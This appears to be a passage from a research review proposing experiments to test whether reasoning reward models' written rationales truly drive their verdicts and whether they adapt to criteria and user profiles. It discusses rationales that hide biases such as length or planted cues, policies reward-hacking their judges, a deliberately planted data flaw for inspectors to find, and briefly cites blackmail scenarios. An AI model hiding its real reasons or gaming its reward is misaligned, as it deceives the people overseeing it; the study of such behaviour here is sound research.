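A profile can replace these general leanings with assumptions about a particular group. Zhang and colleagues tested how well o3 predicted PRISM users' choices when given different kinds of information about them. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no personal information, 63.3% with details such as age, religion and ethnicity, and 64.2% with users' own statements of how an AI should respond. The sample was small, but the results suggest that guessing people's preferences from demographic details risks stereotyping them for very little gain in accuracy.

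Even a detailed profile leaves many of a person's preferences unspecified. Two of the tutoring study's authors read the same descriptions of students and disagreed in 30% of cases about which answer the student would prefer. A language model has to fill such gaps with assumptions. Puech and colleagues cite earlier findings that simulated users can misrepresent both the opinions of groups and the variety of opinion within them.

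Zhang and colleagues checked whether P-GenRM performs worse for small groups. In PRISM, accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across groups of 18 to 930 examples, and the average over groups was almost the same as the overall accuracy. But these groups were clusters of people with similar inferred preferences, so the check does not show whether the model works as well for, say, religious minorities or older people as for others.

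Written personas are easier for users to correct than numerical weights. A user who reads "prefers religious explanations" can object to it, but most people can't interpret a weight of −0.37 on an unnamed feature. However, correcting the persona only helps if the reward model's verdict depends on it.

A readable persona can also expose beliefs that the user never chose to disclose. Ghate and colleagues argue that systems that build profiles of users should get their explicit permission, explain how the data is used and let them inspect or delete it. They also warn that someone could use the same techniques to push users towards particular ideological positions. A detailed account of what a person finds persuasive would make that easier.

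### Serving one user and settling disagreements

Personal reward models work best when each user can get a different answer. The policy then needs information about the user too. Without it, the policy has to treat users who prefer formal answers the same as those who prefer casual ones, however accurate the rewards were in training.

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as a forum's moderation rule or a chatbot's default reply to an unknown visitor. Even a reward model that predicted each person's preferences perfectly would not determine which option to adopt. Suppose rule A is worth 1 point more than rule B to each of 60 people, and B is worth 3 points more than A to each of 40 others. A wins a vote by 60 to 40, but B produces the larger total benefit, 120 points against 60.

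Written reasons might help people find a compromise, for example if they showed that the 40 objected to only one clause of rule A. But someone still has to decide how much each person's preference counts. Ordinary training on pooled data implicitly gives more influence to whoever supplied more examples. In PRISM, the largest of the groups that Zhang and colleagues identified would have about 50 times the influence of the smallest.

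## Tests that would settle the claims

Most studies so far changed several things at once, or measured verdicts without checking the reasons behind them. More decisive experiments would test each meaning of "transparent" and "adaptable" separately on one trained reasoning reward model, such as RM-R1. Researchers have already run parts of several of these experiments, mostly on other kinds of model.

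### Editing the rationale

If a reward model's rationale determines its verdict, changing the rationale should change the verdict. To test this, a researcher keeps the prompt and the two answers the same and edits a rationale that the model has written. The researcher deletes the closing sentence that names the winner, since the verdict would almost certainly repeat it, and reverses one of the reasons. The researcher then measures the probabilities of "A" and "B" without letting the model write anything more.

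This test can be more precise with RM-R1 because the model assigns weights to its criteria. If it gives accuracy 40% and tone 10%, reversing its point about accuracy should shift the verdict more than reversing its point about tone, and rewording a reason without changing its meaning should hardly shift the verdict. A model would fail if its verdict stayed the same after its main reason was reversed.

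No published test seems to have done this with a reward model for text. The closest is *Seeing the Edit* (2026), which tests a detector that reasons in writing about whether a photo has been edited and then gives a verdict. For each of 3,900 images, the researchers replaced the detector's reasoning with reasoning it had written about a different photo. The detector called every image authentic when given reasoning about a photo it had judged authentic, and called every image edited when given reasoning about an edited one. A second version, trained further with reinforcement learning, followed the substituted reasoning for 91% of the edited images and 88% of the authentic ones.

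The detector's verdict clearly depends on its reasoning, but it also follows reasoning that is false for the given image. The swapped texts presumably included their conclusions, so the verdicts may have depended on the closing sentences rather than the analysis.

A model that resists false reasons causes the opposite difficulty, because rejecting a bad argument is good judgment but looks like indifference to reasons in an editing test. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) used 400 pairs of actions in a simulated household and inserted a plausible but wrong rationale for the worse action. The original model followed the rationale 82% of the time, while the trained model followed it 28% of the time. The trained model still made some use of its own reasoning, since its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.8% when it had to choose without any.

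A fair test should therefore insert mostly true reasons. When two answers are close in quality, a reward model sampled repeatedly will sometimes favour one and sometimes the other, which gives the researcher rationales for both sides that the model wrote itself. A model's own text can also influence it more than text from elsewhere. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models barely changed what the model did, while sentences resampled from the model itself in the same context reduced some of these behaviours by up to 100%. If handwritten edits don't change a verdict, that is therefore only weak evidence that the rationale doesn't matter.

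The pairs should also vary in difficulty. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), edits to the reasoning had less effect when the model already strongly preferred an action (a correlation of −0.42). A test with only easy pairs would make rationales look less important than they are.

### Inserting errors and cutting the reasoning short

*RFEval* runs an editing test on reasoning models in general. It places flawed reasoning at the start of the model's own and lets the model continue. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law, each time with a subtle error that leads to a particular wrong answer. A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

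- In the original run, the reasoning and the answer agree.
- In the run with the inserted error, they also agree, or the model identifies the step it is departing from.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

The twelve open models in the test failed on 49.7% of the outputs, usually by not meeting the second condition. For example, a model might continue from the flawed reasoning and then give the right answer without explaining the change. The average score was 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, compared with 70% for legal questions. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% for one family of models and from 61% to 51% for another.

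A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used as the base for one version of RM-R1, scored 64%. The model gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge, scored 27.5%, the second-lowest result. The third condition is questionable because it counts a model as unfaithful if the model spots the inserted error, explains it and returns to its original answer, leaving both its conclusion and its answer unchanged. A version of the test for reward models should count these explained corrections separately.

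An older method removes reasoning instead of changing it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023, in which a model has to answer before it has finished reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* cuts the reasoning after every token and calculates

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after k tokens, and p_T is that probability after all T tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. A judge whose probability for "A" is 52% before the reasoning, 60% halfway through and 97% at the end would get a much higher result than one that goes from 95% to 96% to 97%.

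In the paper's main experiment, a small Qwen model learned 40 reasoning tasks by outcome supervision. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where causal importance ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so the model apparently never needed the reasoning. Preference pairs may often not require reasoning either, because a model can guess the better of two answers without much analysis.

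Neither an early decision nor a strong dependence on the rationale proves whether the rationale is faithful. A model that decides early may have used the same considerations before writing them down. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) examines fact-checking models that can fill in text in any order. They reached a verdict within the first few steps and then wrote a justification, but the verdict also depended on that justification. When the researchers imposed a wrong verdict, the justification contradicted it in 44% of cases, supported it with faulty logic in 37%, and supported it with invented facts in 13%.

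A reward model could likewise pass the editing test while having a bias that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. It might favour an answer for its length, write that the answer is more accurate, and then base its verdict on what it has written. Only a test that controls the original cause, in this case length, would expose the bias.

### Planted cues with the reasons written first

The existing cue experiments need three changes. The judge should be a trained reward model that writes its reasons before its verdict. The cues should include both labels and features that a policy could exploit, such as padding or headings. Researchers should count acknowledgements only in cases where the cue changed the verdict, because a missing acknowledgement is most informative in those cases.

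Some verdicts will change by chance. If moving the cue from one answer to the other changed 30 verdicts in 100, and simply repeating the judgment changed 10, about a third of the changes would have nothing to do with the cue. Even a judge that always reported the cue's influence would then mention it in only about two thirds of the changed verdicts. Marioriyad and colleagues limited this problem by having their judges always choose the most probable next token.

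A useful comparison would be between two versions of one reward model, trained with outcome supervision and with rationale supervision. Suppose that one version acknowledges the cue in 10% of changed verdicts and the other in 30%. The number of changed verdicts needed from each version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.10 and 0.30,

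n = (1.11 + 0.46)² / 0.04 ≈ 62

Each version has to judge about 200 pairs if the cue changes 30% of verdicts, or about 520 if it changes only 12%, as in some tests of stronger judges.

Testers could also ask the judge why its verdict changed. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts reasoning that makes a model leave something out of its answer, then asks the model why and classifies the reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. Classifying the judge's replies the same way would show whether it invents a reason or gives no clear one.

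### Comparing the model with a single expert

Studies of human consistency lack a baseline for how well one expert's reasons match those of others. Three experts could explain their choices on 200 new pairs without seeing one another's comments. Researchers would then score each expert's reasons against those of the other two, and the reward model's reasons against those of the same two. A reward model that scored as well as the experts would be human-consistent in a meaningful sense, even if its score looked low. People, or several language models from different developers, should do the scoring, because a single model may give credit for reasons that resemble its own.

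### A flaw for people to find

Whether rationales help people is a separate question that needs a trial with human inspectors. Researchers could change some labels in a preference dataset so that answers citing an invented source win, then train a generative and a scalar reward model on it. Edit tests on answers would confirm that the flaw is about equally strong in both models. The bonus that Wang, Hao and colleagues used to study reward hacking would not work here because they added it outside the judge, so no rationale could have mentioned it.

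The inspectors would form three groups. One would see only the generative model's scores, another would see the same scores with rationales, and the third would see the scalar model's scores with explanations from an outside system such as RewardExplainer. Many of RewardExplainer's proposals failed the edit tests that He and colleagues ran, so some of the third group's explanations would be misleading. All the inspectors could submit their own answers for scoring, as a developer would.

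Each inspector would spend an hour on a flawed model and an hour on a sound one, without knowing which was which, and then name any flaw they found. Without the sound model, a group that suspected everything would appear to do best. If 30% of one group and 60% of another found the flaw, 42 people per group would be enough to detect the difference with the same 80% power.

If the group with rationales clearly did best, that would support the claim that generative models are easier to inspect. If the group with outside explanations did equally well, developers could get the same benefit from a scalar model. If people with rationales did worse than people with scores alone, that would suggest the rationales were falsely reassuring them. The trial should include at least one flaw that the rationales tend to mention and one that they tend to omit. The cue test can identify both beforehand.

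### Four reward models from one base model

For written criteria, the open question is whether a reward model adapts because it reads the criteria or because it writes reasons. Four reward models would separate these explanations:

| | No criteria in the input | Criteria in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only a verdict | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Writes reasons first | Model 3 | Model 4 |

All four models would start from the same base model and learn from the same pairs. The main test would use pairs whose right answer depends on which of two opposite criteria is applied. Models 1 and 3, which don't see the criteria, must score 50% on these, so the informative comparison is between models 2 and 4. If they scored 80% and 81%, reading the criteria would explain nearly all the adaptability. If they scored 65% and 81%, writing reasons would matter a great deal. Tests on unfamiliar subjects, such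 as code for models trained on chat, would show whether writing reasons also helps with new tasks.

Giving both kinds of model equal computation is harder to arrange. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues used an eight-GPU machine for 24 hours to train a criterion-reading model that doesn't write reasons, and for 512 hours to train one that does. With the same computation, a developer could train 21 models that don't write reasons and average their scores. A fair test would compare that average with the scores of a single model that writes reasons.

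*RLBFF* comes closest to a full version of this design. Wang and colleagues trained two verdict-only models from the same Llama model, one on varied criteria and the other on a single fixed criterion, which is much like having none. The first scored 4.9 points higher on JudgeBench. Their model that gives reasons started from a different base model, and they did not train a matching version without criteria.

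*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) varied reasoning effort and user profiles, instead of criteria. It tested four prompted judges at low and high effort, with and without a profile, on 800 pairs of answers that real users had chosen between. On average, the profile raised accuracy by 1.3 points at low effort and 1.4 at high effort, so more reasoning did not help the judges use it. More reasoning made three of the four judges less accurate overall. However, the gains were small, the profiles were very general, and a judge at low effort may still reason a little.

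Hong and colleagues also trained two reward models from the same base model on the same choices. The generative model scored 76.9% and the Bradley–Terry model 59.5%, but the generative model compared both answers, while the Bradley–Terry model scored each one separately. In a four-model test, every model should receive both answers together.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested prompted judges with and without written reasons and checked whether their scores agreed with their choices between answers. Without reasons, agreement generally fell when the answers were easy to tell apart. When the answers were hard to tell apart, agreement fell for weaker judges but stayed stable or improved slightly for a few of the strongest. The result of a four-model test could therefore depend on the strength of the base model, so researchers should repeat the test with at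 least two base models.

### People who disagree, and profiles that belong to someone else

A test of personal adaptation should use pairs on which two people made opposite choices. As with reversed criteria, a reward model that gives everyone the same verdict would score 50%. The people should be real, because a language model simulating them may reproduce the same stereotypes that the reward model relies on.

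The control is to give the reward model someone else's profile. If its accuracy is 70% with a person's own profile and about 50% with a random stranger's, the model is using personal information. A stricter control uses the profile of a stranger of the same age, region and education. If accuracy stays near 70%, the model has learned only about the demographic group.

Hong and colleagues ran part of this control. Their profiles cover seven facts about the user, including age, region, schooling and how often they give negative feedback. With the true profile, their generative reward model's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to human annotators' 82.7%. An empty profile changed its accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facts changed it by 7.3. The effect was largest, at 17.4 points, on pairs that differed in style. The model evidently uses the profile, but a reversed profile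 describes an invented person, so the test doesn't show whether the model can tell apart two real people of the same age and education.

To find out whether written reasons contribute, researchers could repeat the four-model design with profiles in place of criteria.

### Repeating the tests after training a policy

A reward model could pass all these tests on ordinary answers but fail them on answers from a policy that has learned to exploit it. Researchers should therefore train a policy against each reward model and repeat the tests on its answers from the beginning, middle and end of training. If the share of rationales that acknowledge a cue fell from 60% to 20% during training, for example, the rationales would be least informative late in training, when developers need them to detect exploitation.

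Liu and colleagues have already trained policies that would suit an editing test. In one case, GPT-4.1 judged a policy's answer to be better than o3-mini's, partly because o3-mini's answer was "missing the required format, script, and dependencies". Researchers could remove this objection from the rationale and see whether the verdict changed. If it did, the objection would be the mistake that the policy was exploiting. If not, correcting it would not fix the judge.

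### What the tests would cost

The cost estimates below use the training times from *RLBFF* and assume $3 per GPU-hour, $50 an hour for experts and inspectors, and $20 an hour for ordinary users. They exclude researchers' salaries.

| Test | Main expense | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Editing rationales | 20 hours of checking the edits | $1,000 |
| Planted cues, two reward models | 25 hours of reading rationales | $1,300 |
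| Comparison with single experts | 600 explanations of 15 minutes each | $7,500 |
| Inspection trial, one flaw | 126 inspectors for two hours, four reward models | $38,000 |
| Four reward models with equal computation | 2,048 hours on an eight-GPU machine | $49,000 |
| People who disagree | 200 people for one hour | $4,000 |
| Repeating the tests after training | 864 hours on an eight-GPU machine per policy | $21,000 per policy |

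The first two tests can use reward models that are already released, so a small university group could run them in a few weeks. They are worth running first because a reward model whose verdicts don't depend on its rationale, or whose rationales never include a planted cue, is a poor candidate for an expensive trial with human inspectors. Training smaller models would cost less, but the results might not hold for large ones.
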